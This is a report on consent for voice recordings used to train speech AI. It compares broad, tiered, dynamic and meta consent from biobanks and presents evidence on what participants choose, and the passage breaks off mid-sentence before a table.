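# Consent models for collecting voice recordings used to train speech AI

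## What does a person agree to when their voice is recorded for AI?

Speech AI is software that turns speech into text, produces speech from text, or works out something about the person talking. Developers train it on recordings of people. Some of these people read sentences into a phone app for that purpose, while others were speaking in a parliament, on a podcast or in a YouTube video without AI training in mind. In this report, the contributor is the person recorded, the collector is the organisation that makes or assembles the recordings, and a speech corpus is an organised set of recordings, usually with transcripts and some facts about the speakers.

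Consent is hard to get right for voice recordings because the collector often doesn't know where a recording will end up. Medical researchers faced the same problem decades ago with biobanks, which store blood, tissue and DNA for studies that nobody has planned yet. Some biobanks ask donors for one broad agreement, some offer a menu of separate agreements, and some let donors change their choices over time. How well these approaches suit voice recordings depends on what people can do with a recording.

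### Where ten seconds of speech can go

Suppose a woman reads two sentences into an app, which takes about ten seconds. That is a normal length for a training clip. *Raon-OpenTTS* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) pooled 240 million English clips with an average length of 9.2 seconds. The simplest thing the collector can do with her clip is have someone listen to it, check that she read the right words and type a transcript.

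The clip can then help train a speech recogniser. According to *From Speech to Subtitles* (2025), current recognisers have two main parts, an encoder that converts the sound into lists of numbers and a decoder that converts those numbers into text. During training, the program predicts the transcript, compares its prediction with the correct one and adjusts its internal settings to make later predictions more accurate. Whisper, a widely used recogniser, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, so the woman's ten seconds would be about one part in 245 million. Training does not always require transcripts, and AssemblyAI's Universal model used 12.5 million hours of unlabelled audio. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) attributes Whisper's robustness to the diversity of its data, which gives collectors a reason to record as many different voices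 as they can.

Speech synthesis works the other way, from text to audio. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (Arata and Kurihara, 2026) describes a design in which a program first splits audio into tokens, each drawn from a fixed set of 65,536 possible sounds. Each second becomes 50 tokens, so the woman's clip becomes 500. The synthesiser learns to predict the next token from the text and the tokens so far, much as a chatbot predicts the next piece of a word. To set the voice, the user starts with a short reference clip, and the model continues in the same voice. In this method, called zero-shot synthesis, the model imitates a speaker it never trained on. VALL-E, an early system of this kind, needed a three-second clip.

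Developers train speech models directly to imitate voices. *Phoenix TTS* (2026) used pairs of clips by the same speaker, giving the model one as a sample and having it generate the other. A person whose recordings are used this way helps the model learn to copy voices in general, and her own contribution is lost among the others. If someone then gives the model her clip as the sample, the output sounds like her. Consent to training does not obviously cover this use. Clips recorded for speech recognition can also be used to train speech synthesis. Kim and colleagues deliberately mixed recognition corpora with audiobooks, European Parliament sessions and 335,000 hours of YouTube.

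Software that identifies speakers relies on a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that captures what is distinctive about a voice. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to make one, in which engineers train a network to tell apart the speakers in a large corpus, then keep the numbers from one of its inner layers. Clips of any length yield lists of the same length, and two lists are usually compared by cosine similarity (*Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, 2025). The score for lists *a* and *b* is *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which approaches 1 as their directions get closer. If the score passes a set threshold, the software treats the two voices as the same person's. On one standard benchmark, a well-known system had an equal error rate of 0.87%, and a later one had 0.39%. This is the error rate at the threshold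 where a system accepts wrong speakers as often as it rejects right ones.

The woman's clip might help build a tool that recognises other people, or someone might run the finished tool on her clip and store the resulting list of numbers, called an embedding. An embedding can also control the voice a synthesiser produces. *Optimality of FSQ Tokens for Continuous Diffusion for Categorical Data* (2026) explains that in CosyVoice2, the speech tokens mainly hold the words, and an embedding of the target speaker supplies the voice.

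Other developers train models to predict health from speech, which requires recordings linked to diagnoses. The collector may also pass the clip to another company. *Using voice and speech data in healthcare* (Malo, Bouhouita-Guermech and colleagues, 2026), a review of 65 articles, cites a warning that well-being apps can sell users' information to data brokers, firms with which the users have no dealings. Or the collector may publish the clip for anyone to download, and then it cannot recall the copies.

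### What a voice carries besides words

A voice recording captures the speaker's traits, tone of voice and surroundings along with the words, even if the collector wants only the words. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) adds that the surroundings can include other people talking in the background.

How much software can extract varies a lot by trait. Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, trained small classifiers on embeddings of celebrities' speech from YouTube and tested them on single clips:

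| Trait | Accuracy from one clip | Weighted random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 classes) | 99% | 55% |
| Age (3 bands) | 76% | 71% |
| Accent (29 classes) | 64% | 39% |
| Profession (6 classes) | 53% | 42% |

The age result is barely better than guessing. The researchers used nationality as a stand-in for accent. The profession result may partly reflect the recording setting, since embeddings also retain traces of the recording channel, as Yang and colleagues point out.

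General-purpose audio models show a similar pattern without any special training for the task. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 of them could guess personal facts from clips. The models it classes as open-source averaged 93% on gender but 26% on both income and accent, with refusals counted as misses. One model reached 61% on income. People still do better on some of these tasks, though they can't get through nearly as many clips as a model can. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that people placed speakers in the correct one of three age groups 95% of the time, against 76% for the best model, and told native from non-native accents 98.5% of the time, against 90%.

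A voice recording may also reveal signs of illness. *The Human Voice as a Digital Health Solution Leveraging Artificial Intelligence* (Muddaloor, Baraskar and colleagues, 2025) reviews work linking changes in the voice to Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease, heart failure and lung conditions. One study of a single person's speech over eleven years suggested that changes were detectable five years before the person was diagnosed with Parkinson's. Many of the studies are small, and as of May 2025 neither the US nor the European medicines regulator had approved a vocal biomarker (a feature of the voice that reliably indicates a condition). Even so, recordings with bland content may still carry health information. *HPP-Voice* (2025) used 7,188 recordings of adults counting aloud for 30 seconds, linked to up to 15 health conditions per speaker. Embeddings of the recordings predicted health conditions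 better than demographic data did.

### What makes consent valid

Research ethics usually requires that the collector disclose what will happen to the recording, and that the contributor understand the disclosure, be free to refuse and be able to withdraw later.

Disclosure is easiest to do well for uses the collector already has in mind, because a collector can't disclose a use that nobody has thought of yet. For *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a corpus of Kenyan languages, the team told contributors how it would use and store their data, let them ask questions, and required their consent before they could create a profile in the recording app. For *A Multimodal Virtual Reality Data Acquisition Platform and Dataset*, a team at Tufts University gave more detail about where the recordings would go, telling participants that de-identified versions would be put in a public repository for research, teaching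 and conference talks.

Malo and colleagues cite research on how hard it is to explain, when someone signs a consent form, the long-term harm a leaked recording might do. A contributor can read an accurate sentence about improving speech technology without realizing that her recording could be used to make a synthetic copy of her voice. *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups*, an interview study of companies that assess health from voices, proposes as a minimum standard that consent be written and opt-in, that contributors be able to withdraw, and that they be told plainly that someone might re-identify them from their voices.

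*RedVox* (2026), a safety test for speech models, sets a good example of free choice. Its organisers asked for separate, explicit and revocable consent, and people could take part without giving it. But the participants were unpaid researchers in speech and AI safety, who were about as well informed as contributors can be. Someone who has to accept model training to use an app or get paid is under more pressure to agree.

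If people are promised that they can withdraw their recordings, there must be a way for them to do so. *EgoSpeak* (2025) released only the identifiers of YouTube videos, so a video that its owner deletes also drops out of the dataset. This gives control to the uploader, who may not be the speaker, and deleting the video doesn't affect copies or models that others have already made.

### Permissions that are not consent

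Collectors often treat some other permission as a substitute for the speaker's consent. The most common is a copyright licence, in which the owner of the rights in a recording allows others to copy and reuse it. The owner may be a broadcaster or publisher, and the speaker may have had no say. *AURAL* (2026) describes a corpus built from public videos, podcasts, films and older datasets, each with its own licence. It acknowledges that the speakers had not consented to this use and gives that as a reason for limiting release.

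Licence and consent can also set different limits on the same work. For *PEDBench* (2026), a test of whether software can detect pronunciation errors, researchers wanted to try commercial recognisers on children's speech. The licence of the CMU Kids corpus barred them from sending its audio to third parties. Their own new recordings came with consent for such testing but not for public release, so they will keep them private. Speakers of African languages gave informed consent for the WAXAL corpus, which its makers released under CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone reuse material if they give credit. The recognition models trained by the *WaxalNet* (2026) team come with guidelines against non-consensual voice cloning, but people can download the recordings directly without using those models.

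Terms of service are an even weaker form of permission. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) describes agreements in which users purportedly consent to AI uses without being fully aware of it. Accepting these terms may bind users legally, but it doesn't show that they understood what they agreed to. *EgoSpeak* similarly counted its data as collected with informed consent because people in podcasts and interviews had probably agreed to be recorded and to have the recordings shared. Agreeing to share a recording with an audience is different from agreeing to let it train a model.

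A legal basis is the ground on which the law allows an organisation to use personal data. In Europe consent is one of several such grounds, and the *RedVox* organisers explained the legal basis for participation separately from the public release of the data. American rules also allow a good deal of research without consent. Clayton, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications*, explain that studies that collect data directly from people typically need consent, while studies that reuse existing records often do not, particularly when the identifying details have been removed. They report that some people think researchers should ask for consent even when the rules don't require it. Others reply that consent gives participants little real privacy protection, so it can never justify broad sharing on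 its own, and that requiring it can skew a dataset when some groups agree less often than others. Both sides have a point, and the second shows why voice projects should not rely on signed consent to keep recordings secure.

### How far biobanks are a fair comparison

Some voice collections are now designed like biobanks, which keep samples for years without knowing which studies will need them. Clayton and colleagues describe Bridge2AI, a US National Institutes of Health programme that builds health datasets, including one of voices, with no specific hypothesis in mind. Older recordings have also been reused for purposes far removed from the original one. *Quantifying healthy aging in older veterans* used Library of Congress interviews with 2,447 American veterans of the Second World War to estimate the speakers' age and remaining years of life from their voices. *VoxKnesset* (Marmor, Zulti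 and colleagues, 2026) turned 2,300 hours of Israeli parliamentary speech into a resource for modelling how voices age. These projects may not have harmed anyone, but a consent form written for the original recordings is unlikely to have mentioned either use.

Voice recordings and DNA can both identify people and even give clues about their relatives, though the clues in a voice are much weaker. In *Kinship Verification Using Voice*, Mishra and Kinnunen (2026) tested whether software could tell that two different speakers belonged to the same family. Off-the-shelf embeddings had an equal error rate of 39.7%, compared with 50% for chance. Their best trained method overall had a rate of 32.0% on the harder test, which excluded same-speaker pairs. DNA remains the gold standard for establishing kinship. A genome also stays nearly the same for life, while a recorded voice varies with age, mood,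 health and microphone, which is why Yang and colleagues object to the word "voiceprint".

In other respects, voice is the riskier material. A blood sample eventually runs out, but an audio file, like a genome sequence, can be copied without limit. A stolen recording might also let a caller pass as the speaker on the telephone, which a stolen DNA sequence would not. The interviews in *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (2025) show that voice actors' recordings are both a creative product and a biometric marker. Their livelihoods are therefore at stake too, since they may have to compete for work with their own recordings.

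People also expose their voices every day in calls, meetings and videos, so someone who refuses one collector may still be easy to record elsewhere. This weakens the protection that any one consent form can offer. The form still matters because contributors supply details such as a transcript, an age and a diagnosis on particular terms, and a clean clip with those details is far more useful to a developer than speech picked up in a café.

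Malo and colleagues would adapt existing ethical frameworks to voice rather than treat it as a wholly new problem, and would learn from genomics, including from its gaps in oversight. That seems right for collections run like biobanks. *HUPA*, a paper on a Spanish voice corpus, reports that Bridge2AI-Voice publishes only features derived from the recordings of its 833 participants and releases the raw audio only to approved users who accept conditions. Extending this approach to one rule for every kind of recording is less convincing. *Towards a speech-based digital biomarker for cognitive impairment* limits audio sharing to requests made within a scientific collaboration, and to the 837 participants who had agreed to further non-commercial research. A company that scrapes podcasts has no such list of participants, and often has no ethics committee or access committee. Biobank consent depends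 heavily on those committees, because donors agree to studies that nobody has yet described and trust someone else to reject the bad ones.

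## How do broad, tiered and dynamic consent work in biobanks?

Biobanks developed new consent models because specific consent, the older standard, would require them to go back to every donor for each new study. Under specific consent, a person agrees to one study after learning who will run it, its purpose and its risks, but biobanks collect samples before most of the studies that will use them have been planned.

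Manson (2019), in *The biobank consent debate*, describes the practical problems with asking donors to consent again to each new use. Asking again takes money away from research, and donors become harder to reach as the years pass. Email speeds up the requests but not necessarily the answers. Manson imagines a biobank with 30,000 participants who want to decide on each use separately. Each of them has to click to respond, and the biobank needs a policy for those who never do. Keeping records also gets harder, since a long project may end up with several rounds of paper forms in several institutions, as Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic Consent*.

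### Broad consent: one agreement to many studies

Under broad consent, participants agree once to a range of future research instead of being asked repeatedly. Definitions differ on how wide that range can be. Budin-Ljøsne and colleagues cite one that requires a broadly specified range of options and another that allows unspecified research with a few restrictions on its content or process. Blanket consent has no such restrictions. Dutch ethics boards generally reject blanket consent, according to *Governing the research-care divide in clinical biobanking*, and expect a biobank to name a research area and keep the actual uses under review.

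UK Biobank, a large British collection of samples and health data, is a well-known example of broad consent. Participants agreed that it could follow their health for many years through medical and other records, store their samples and let researchers use the material in anonymised form. They don't choose which studies use it. UK Biobank tells them that it shares data only with approved researchers, for health-related research in the public interest, and that some of these researchers work for companies.

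The consent record can be short because everyone accepted much the same terms. The people who review applications later check whether each proposed study falls within the range that participants accepted. If it does, nobody asks the participants again; otherwise, the biobank usually has to seek new consent, as Bruns and Winkler (2024) explain in *Dynamic consent*.

Even with careful review, a regulator may decide that the original agreement was too vague. Sweden's data protection authority temporarily suspended LifeGene, a population biobank, after it had already recruited many people. Budin-Ljøsne and colleagues report that the authority did not think the broad consent described the research well enough to meet forthcoming rules.

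### Tiered consent: a menu of permissions

Some biobanks let donors make exceptions to broad consent. In Latvia, for instance, donors can rule out particular uses of their samples, according to *Public awareness of and attitudes towards research biobanks in Latvia*. Tiered consent goes further by dividing the agreement into parts that donors answer separately.

*Whole genome sequencing in (recurrent) glioblastoma* (Hasner, van Opijnen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from cancer care. Reading a patient's whole genome can turn up unexpected findings, which a clinic can sort into four packages: risks of diseases that doctors can treat or prevent, risks of diseases they can't, findings that matter to relatives or future children, and findings of unknown relevance. The patient opts in to the packages she wants. In Dutch practice, the clinic first asks whether the patient wants any genetic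 information at all, and offers the packages only if she does.

Tiered consent can cover data sharing in the same way, with participants choosing among recipients or types of research instead of types of result. Staff then have to store each person's answers and check all of them before releasing anything. A committee may still decide which projects to accept within each tier.

A consent menu covers only the uses its designers thought to list. If a new use fits none of the categories, the biobank has to ask participants again or forgo that use. The number of options also affects what participants decide, according to *Research participants’ perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*, a review of studies with people who had gone through the consent process.

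### Dynamic consent: choices that stay open

With dynamic consent, participants get an account, usually on a website, where they can read about the research and change their choices. Budin-Ljøsne and colleagues describe using such a platform to manage consent and keep up a two-way conversation with participants. In RUDY, a British study of rare diseases of the bones, joints and blood vessels, people register online, discuss the study with a researcher by telephone and then sign electronically or send in a form. On another platform, PEER, participants use a grid to mark the kinds of access they approve. The platform can pass their current choices directly to the research database.

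If a new use comes up, researchers can ask participants through the platform to consent to that use alone. How often they must do so depends on how dynamic consent is defined. Bruns and Winkler reserve the name for a model in which researchers ask about every new study, so they regard it as specific consent with better technology. Budin-Ljøsne and colleagues say that dynamic and specific consent are different, and that someone can give broad consent on a dynamic platform. Some arguments against dynamic consent apply only to asking about every study.

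### The CHRIS form, question by question

The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study shows how the models fit together. It recruited 13,393 adults in an Alpine valley in northern Italy between 2011 and 2018 to study health and ageing. Its organisers planned to collect genetic data, family trees and answers about drug use and mental health, and to use them for decades.

The organisers of the CHRIS study had practical reasons to look for a new kind of consent. *Legal issues in governing genetic biobanks* (Piciocchi, Ducato and colleagues, 2017) describes unusually strict Italian rules that tied genetic data to listed purposes. Asking every participant to consent again for each study would have been too expensive, and the organisers also thought that broad consent alone was ethically inadequate for such sensitive data. According to *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS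 study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022), they chose what they called an interactive model, before the term "dynamic consent" became common.

*The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study* (Pattaro, Gögele and colleagues, 2015) describes a consent process that starts with a brochure sent to participants at home. At the study centre, they watch a nine-minute film about the research, its risks and their rights, ask an assistant questions and fill in the consent form on a screen. The paper reports that the film cut the assistants' explanations from about 20 minutes to less than five. The assistants also noticed fewer and better-focused questions. They took this as a sign that participants understood more, though nobody seems to have tested whether they did.

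The original form had 12 numbered questions, one of them in two parts:

| Subject | Possible answers | Can it change later? |
|---|---|---|
| Visit and tests | Must agree | No |
| Processing of data and samples | Must agree | Only by withdrawing |
| Storage of data | Must agree | Only by withdrawing |
| Sharing with defined partners | Yes or no | Yes |
| Sharing through data portals | Yes or no | Yes |
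| Medical reports | Must choose collection or post | No |
| Creation of family trees | Must confirm awareness | No |
| Re-contact | Yes or no | Yes |
| No economic benefit | Must confirm awareness | No |
| Storage of samples in the biobank | Must agree | Only by withdrawing |
| Death or incapacity | Destroy, anonymise or continue using | Yes |
| Purpose of the research | Must confirm awareness | No |
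| Individual research results | All, none, only those useful for own health, or only those relevant to relatives | Yes |

Participants must answer yes to seven of the thirteen items. Three of these seven mainly confirm that the participant knows a fact, such as that she won't profit from the research, and don't ask permission. If someone answers no to a compulsory item, an assistant explains why the study needs it. Anyone who still says no can't take part.

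The compulsory items make the consent broad, because a participant must accept research across several fields, including heart disease, neurology, metabolism and cancer, and can't accept only the heart research. The rules for access, sharing and oversight are much more specific than the research aims. The sharing questions are tiered, because she can let named partners use her data under contract but keep it out of portals that serve the wider scientific community. The consent is dynamic, because she can log in or phone years later and change any of the five free choices.

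CHRIS stores each answer under the participant's code, so software can filter out people who have refused a given kind of sharing. If a participant refuses all outside sharing, the study can still use their data internally. An internal committee handles everyday requests for data. Three external bodies oversee the study: an ethics board, a scientific board and a committee that evaluates major changes and includes participants.

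CHRIS has had to deal with uses that its first consent form did not cover. When the pandemic began, the team contacted more than 4,000 people through the existing system and collected separate consent online for a COVID-19 study. In 2018, researchers began inviting participants to further studies because they carried particular genes. Such an invitation can itself reveal something about a person's genes, so the team asked participants what they wanted to know. It then rewrote the question about results around four examples of genetic disease, each representing a different level of risk and chance of treatment. The team asks for consent again when it needs something substantially new from participants and otherwise relies on the original consent. Mascalzoni and colleagues, who run the study, acknowledge that they haven't formally evaluated the consent model.

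### Turning answers into codes

The wording of a consent form is hard for software to apply, and committees don't always interpret it the same way. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a ban on "commercial use". Some committees take it to exclude companies. Others take it to exclude commercial purposes, which would let a company use the data for basic research but stop a university from using it to develop a product.

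The Data Use Ontology is a shared vocabulary for such conditions. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, which sets standards for sharing genetic data, approved it in 2019. In 2021 it had 25 terms of two kinds. Permissions state what researchers may study, for example any subject, any health topic or one disease. Modifiers add limits or requirements, such as not-for-profit use only.

Suppose a melanoma researcher at a company is looking for data. She describes her project with the same terms, and the software compares them with the code on each dataset. Because the permissions form a hierarchy, it finds data released for melanoma research, health research or research in general, but not data released only for diabetes research. If her project is commercial, it should also reject a health dataset restricted to not-for-profit use.

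The Broad Institute, an American research centre, uses the codes in a program called DUOS. According to *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*, the program shows the coded conditions to the human committee and tries to reproduce the committee's decision. In one evaluation, the vocabulary covered about 96% of the consent terms in the datasets examined. Such software can check that a project's description matches the conditions, but a person still has to judge whether the description is honest.

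Lawson and colleagues count more than 200,000 coded datasets, of which 203,900 belong to a Japanese network that treats every sample as a dataset. The other organisations on their list had about 2,500 in total. Older collections are harder to code because someone has to interpret the original form. The vocabulary also deliberately leaves out rare and complicated conditions to make it easy to use. A speech corpus would need different permissions, such as permission to train a speech recogniser but not a synthesiser.

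Biobanks usually give one code to a whole dataset, but the Australian platform CTRL applies codes to each person. Haas, Teare and colleagues describe the platform in *‘CTRL’* (2021). They built it for Australian Genomics, a research programme that planned to offer genetic testing to up to 5,000 patients with rare diseases or cancer. Participants watch a three-minute animation, then go through separate steps on the test, the research, the return of results, and the sharing of samples and data. Each statement is short, and participants can click on it for more detail.

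On the pages about results and sharing, participants can answer "not sure", which CTRL treats as a no. This is a sensible default because an undecided person hasn't agreed to anything, but her data may stay unused unless somebody reminds her to return to the question.

The designers first considered letting participants choose which kinds of research each type of organisation could do. This would have produced a large grid, so they settled for separate lists of organisations and research types. The shorter version is easier to complete, but participants cannot, for example, allow universities to study anything while limiting companies to cancer research.

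CTRL sends the study team a daily report of changed choices, passes the most urgent ones straight to the study database and keeps the full history. Participants usually give broad consent on paper first, and those who are happy with that can ignore the website. Haas and colleagues admit that changing a setting can't bring back data that other researchers have already received. If many people change their choices, researchers may struggle to repeat an analysis on the same data.

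### What withdrawal means

Most biobanks offer more than one way to leave. UK Biobank gives its participants three:

| Option | Contact with the participant | New information from health records | Data and samples already held |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further contact | Stops | Continues | Researchers can still use them |
| No further access | Stops | Stops | Researchers can still use them |
| No further use | Stops | Stops | UK Biobank destroys them |

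A participant who is tired of receiving letters may still be happy for the research to continue, and the lightest option lets her stop the letters without withdrawing her data. If full withdrawal were the only choice, the biobank would lose data she was willing to share. CHRIS had an option, which UK Biobank lacks, that let existing studies keep using a person's data and samples but prevented new studies from using them.

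The term "partial withdrawal" can mislead participants because biobanks define it differently. Under Genomics England's form, *Withdrawal from the National Genomic Research Library*, it stops contact, but the organisation keeps collecting new information from the person's health records. At Our Future Health, a British health research programme, it stops both contact and collection, according to the page *How can I leave the programme?* A form should list what stops and what continues instead of relying on the word "partial".

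Destroying the biobank's own copy of the data does not fully undo participation. Our Future Health keeps some data for auditing even after full withdrawal, and tells participants it can't remove their data from research already done. Melham, Moraia and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of withdrawal*, argue that wide sharing and repeated reuse limit what a right to withdraw "at any time" can mean in practice.

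Biobanks have more control when researchers work on a shared platform. UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* describes how DNAnexus handles withdrawals on the biobank's own research platform. From October 2025, researchers could choose to run an update that removed withdrawn participants from their projects. DNAnexus then announced that it would enforce the updates from 1 April 2026. Researchers get at least two weeks' notice, after which they lose access to certain files that contain a withdrawn person until they complete the update. During the voluntary period, copies of a withdrawn person's data could remain in researchers' projects even if the biobank had recorded the withdrawal promptly.

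### Is broad consent informed?

Critics of broad consent argue that a donor can't make an informed decision about a study that nobody has described to her. Manson replies that people can consent to kinds of action as well as to single actions, so a donor knows what she is agreeing to if the biobank truthfully tells her what kinds of research it allows and who may do it. A false or empty description would leave her uninformed, as it would if she were consenting to a single study.

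Bruns and Winkler add that if the objection were right and broad consent could never be informed, a biobank would have to turn down even a donor who understood the arrangement and preferred it. They also distinguish telling people about a study from asking their permission. A biobank with broad consent can announce every new project, and anyone who dislikes one can withdraw.

This addresses the complaint about information well, but withdrawal is a crude way to object to one project. A participant who distrusts one company may also have to leave all the studies she supports. Mascalzoni and colleagues make a similar argument for the CHRIS sharing options, which let participants stay in the study if they no longer want outside sharing.

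Broad consent can also become outdated. In *The 'Expiry Problem' of broad consent for biobank research*, Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm accept that general information can be enough when a person signs, but argue that a biobank's methods, purposes, types of data and governance later change. A description of the biobank that was accurate at signing may therefore be a poor one twenty years later. Regular updates would help participants notice the change, but would not settle whether their original consent still covers it.

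Supporters of broad consent rely on oversight to deal with such changes. Manson notes that in recent versions people agree to a system of independent monitoring as well as to the research. Bruns and Winkler acknowledge that researchers might use vague wording to get consent for studies people would refuse if they knew the details, and the system also guards against this.

A committee can judge whether a study fits the consent agreement, but it can't know whether a particular donor would have said yes. Bruns and Winkler think it doesn't need to, because both sides should be able to rely on the agreement if the study is within its terms and the donor understood how broad they were. This argument is persuasive when the terms are clear, but the disagreement over "commercial use" shows that they often aren't. Lawson and colleagues warn that committees' interpretations can also shift over time.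 Oversight can make up for missing details about future studies only if the consent form gives the committee definite limits to enforce.

### Does more choice help participants?

Supporters of dynamic consent also argue that people should have more control over their data, however well informed they are. Bruns and Winkler respond with the example of Melvin, who allows one genetic study and rejects another, perhaps because he pressed the wrong button or because an unconscious bias led him to favour the study led by a man. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, they argue that respecting autonomy means respecting considered choices, and that researchers have no duty to act on every click.

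This argument would count against nearly all consent. People also join biobanks, or refuse to join, on a whim, and nobody proposes overriding a refusal because the reasons for it are poor. Bruns and Winkler concede that O'Neill's point raises a problem for informed consent in general. Biobanks can also easily avoid the worst cases by not offering the option. CHRIS participants, for instance, can decide about kinds of sharing but can't choose studies by the sex of the lead researcher.

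Two of their other arguments are more convincing. The first is that many of the choices would be trivial, because studies on one platform may differ only in small details. The second is that some concerns are too large for individual consent to address. For example, a woman who thinks medicine neglects women's health wants research in general to change, and controlling her own sample does little to change it.

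More choice also means more work for participants. If researchers ask too often, people may start to agree or refuse out of habit. *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* (Ploug and Holm, 2017) calls this routinisation. Consent given out of habit no longer protects anyone. More frequent messages can also make the important ones harder to spot. Bruns and Winkler worry that researchers will put everything on a website and stop thinking about what people need to know.

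Dynamic consent could also let biobanks avoid responsibility for the studies they approve. *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* describes dynamic consent as the idea that control over all choices can be left to participants. A biobank that took this literally could approve a badly designed study and point out that everyone had been free to refuse. Participants would struggle to catch such problems because they can't inspect a project's security or scientific methods.

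Mascalzoni and colleagues reply that critics misunderstand how dynamic consent works in practice. At CHRIS, participants choose within limits set by its governing bodies, and the team respects their preferences about how often to contact them. The team also offers paper documents and telephone help, because older participants found the website harder to use. This is a fair defence of CHRIS, which kept its committees and doesn't ask participants about every study, but it wouldn't apply to a platform that asked every time or had no committee.

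### Letting people choose how researchers ask

Ploug and Holm propose meta consent as a way to avoid choosing between models. Each person decides in advance what kind of consent request she wants for each type of data or research. She might accept all public research without being asked again, require a separate request each time researchers want to use her patient record, and refuse all commercial research. She can change these settings at any time, and the system reminds her to review them.

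A phone app built for a trial in Denmark offered four settings: ask me every time, ask me about broad categories, always allow and never allow. The app also estimated how many requests a person's settings would generate and how much those settings would limit research. These estimates are useful because few people could work them out from the definitions.

Manson objects that meta consent would be expensive even if most people chose the simplest setting. The biobank would still need a system for asking about individual studies, because anyone could later choose to be asked about each one. It would also have to track everyone's settings and avoid contacting the wrong people. Ploug and Holm respond that a country could build one system for all its health data. Denmark already gives people a personal identification number and an official electronic mailbox, so much of the infrastructure exists.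 Sharing a national system would cut the cost for each biobank, but it would do little for a project that recruits in many countries.

Manson also denies that biobanks owe anyone this choice. If a friend asks to borrow your camera for a long trip and warns you that you won't be able to reach him, he hasn't wronged you. You can say no, and he can ask someone else. Similarly, a biobank can offer one honest set of terms and recruit the people who accept them. In *The case against meta-consent* (2020), Manson concludes that meta consent is permissible but burdensome, and that funders have no ethical reason to pay for it.

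The camera example works because the owner can refuse without losing anything. Most people can turn down a biobank just as easily, since they seldom depend on it for anything. An organisation that makes consent a condition of a job or a service can't use the same defence.

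## What do people choose when they are given consent options?

Most people leave detailed consent choices blank unless asked to make them during sign-up. The largest record of real choices comes from Mackenzie's Mission, an Australian project that told couples how likely they were to have a child with a severe genetic condition. *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 18,212 people who enrolled between November 2019 and March 2022. They could answer ten optional questions, mostly about who might use their samples and data in future and for what. Only 23.5% answered any of them. The rest gave broad consent on a separate page.

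### The page most people never opened

Nearly everyone enrolled through an online portal built on the CTRL platform. The ten questions had their own page, which the portal's dashboard listed as optional, below the link to the test results. A few people used a different form that took them through every page in order, including the page with the ten questions.

| How people enrolled | Number of people | Answered at least one question |
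|---|---|---|
| Portal, no questions to staff about data | 17,950 | 22.6% |
| Portal, in a couple that asked staff about data | 44 | 43.2% |
| Step-by-step form, alone | 86 | 87.2% |
| Step-by-step form, with staff | 132 | 100% |

The step-by-step form also said that the questions were optional. Nobody assigned people to the groups at random. Most of the 86 got the form because they had technical trouble with the portal, and the 132 joined during a pilot in which staff sat with them. The groups are too small and unusual to give a precise estimate of the effect, but differences between their members probably don't explain the whole gap of 65 percentage points.

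The portal's records also show that 91.3% of users who made no choices never opened the consent page. Of the 5,297 people who did open it, 77% answered at least one question, which is much closer to the rate on the step-by-step form. Haas and colleagues conclude that many people who gave broad consent may not have actively preferred it.

### Who people will share with

About 78% of respondents would let universities and not-for-profit organisations use their samples and data, 59.2% would let governments, and 33.7% would let commercial organisations. The type of research mattered less, with 82.2% accepting health research and 68.2% accepting research on populations and ancestry. Just under a third accepted every recipient and every type of research. More than half (57.5%) wanted to be told each time someone shared their data.

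Patients in California ranked recipients in a similar order. In *Patient Perspectives About Decisions to Share Medical Data and Biospecimens for Research* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2019), 1,246 patients at two academic medical centres chose which parts of their records and samples to share, and the centres honoured their choices during the study. While 3.7% refused to share anything with their own hospital, 28.3% refused non-profit institutions and 47.4% refused for-profit ones. Almost three-quarters shared only some items or shared only with some recipients. A single yes-or-no question would have made these people either share more than they wanted or withhold data they were willing to give.

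In *A Survey of U.S Adults' Opinions*, Kaufman, Baker and colleagues (2016) reported on a national survey of 2,601 American adults about a planned health study. They found that 79% would share data with the National Institutes of Health, which was organising the study, 71% with American academics, 52% with drug companies, 44% with other government researchers and 39% with universities abroad. Respondents were imagining a study they hadn't been asked to join, so the order of the recipients is more reliable than the percentages.

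*Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* (Kuo, O'Hanlon and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight British focus groups held in 2024 with 41 people, most of whom had a chronic illness. The participants were most comfortable with a university cancer project that needed limited data for a clear purpose. They were more uneasy about a general research database, and most cautious about a case that combined a child's data, transfer abroad and a company. Some wanted to opt in separately to particular uses or recipients. They also suggested a cooling-off period after the first request and the option to withdraw later.

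Many participants in the groups thought companies had the money to get the work done, and would accept companies making a profit if patients benefited. Some also recognised that AI may need large and varied datasets whose value becomes clear only later, which is hard to reconcile with their wish for data to be used for specific purposes.

### How the form changes the answer

The best evidence on consent forms comes from a randomised trial at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, described in *To share or not to share* (2011). The 323 participants were joining one of six genome studies. One form told them that researchers would release their genomic data publicly and offered no alternative. Another let them choose between public release and no release. A third, tiered form added the option of restricted release through a controlled-access database. At a later visit, staff explained all the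 options to everyone and let them choose again. The share of participants agreeing to public release fell from 83.9% to 53.1%.

The 84% figure is a poor measure of what people wanted, because a third of them had no other option if they wanted to join. McGuire, in *(Genomic) Data Sharing, Privacy, and Academic Research*, gives the results for each form:

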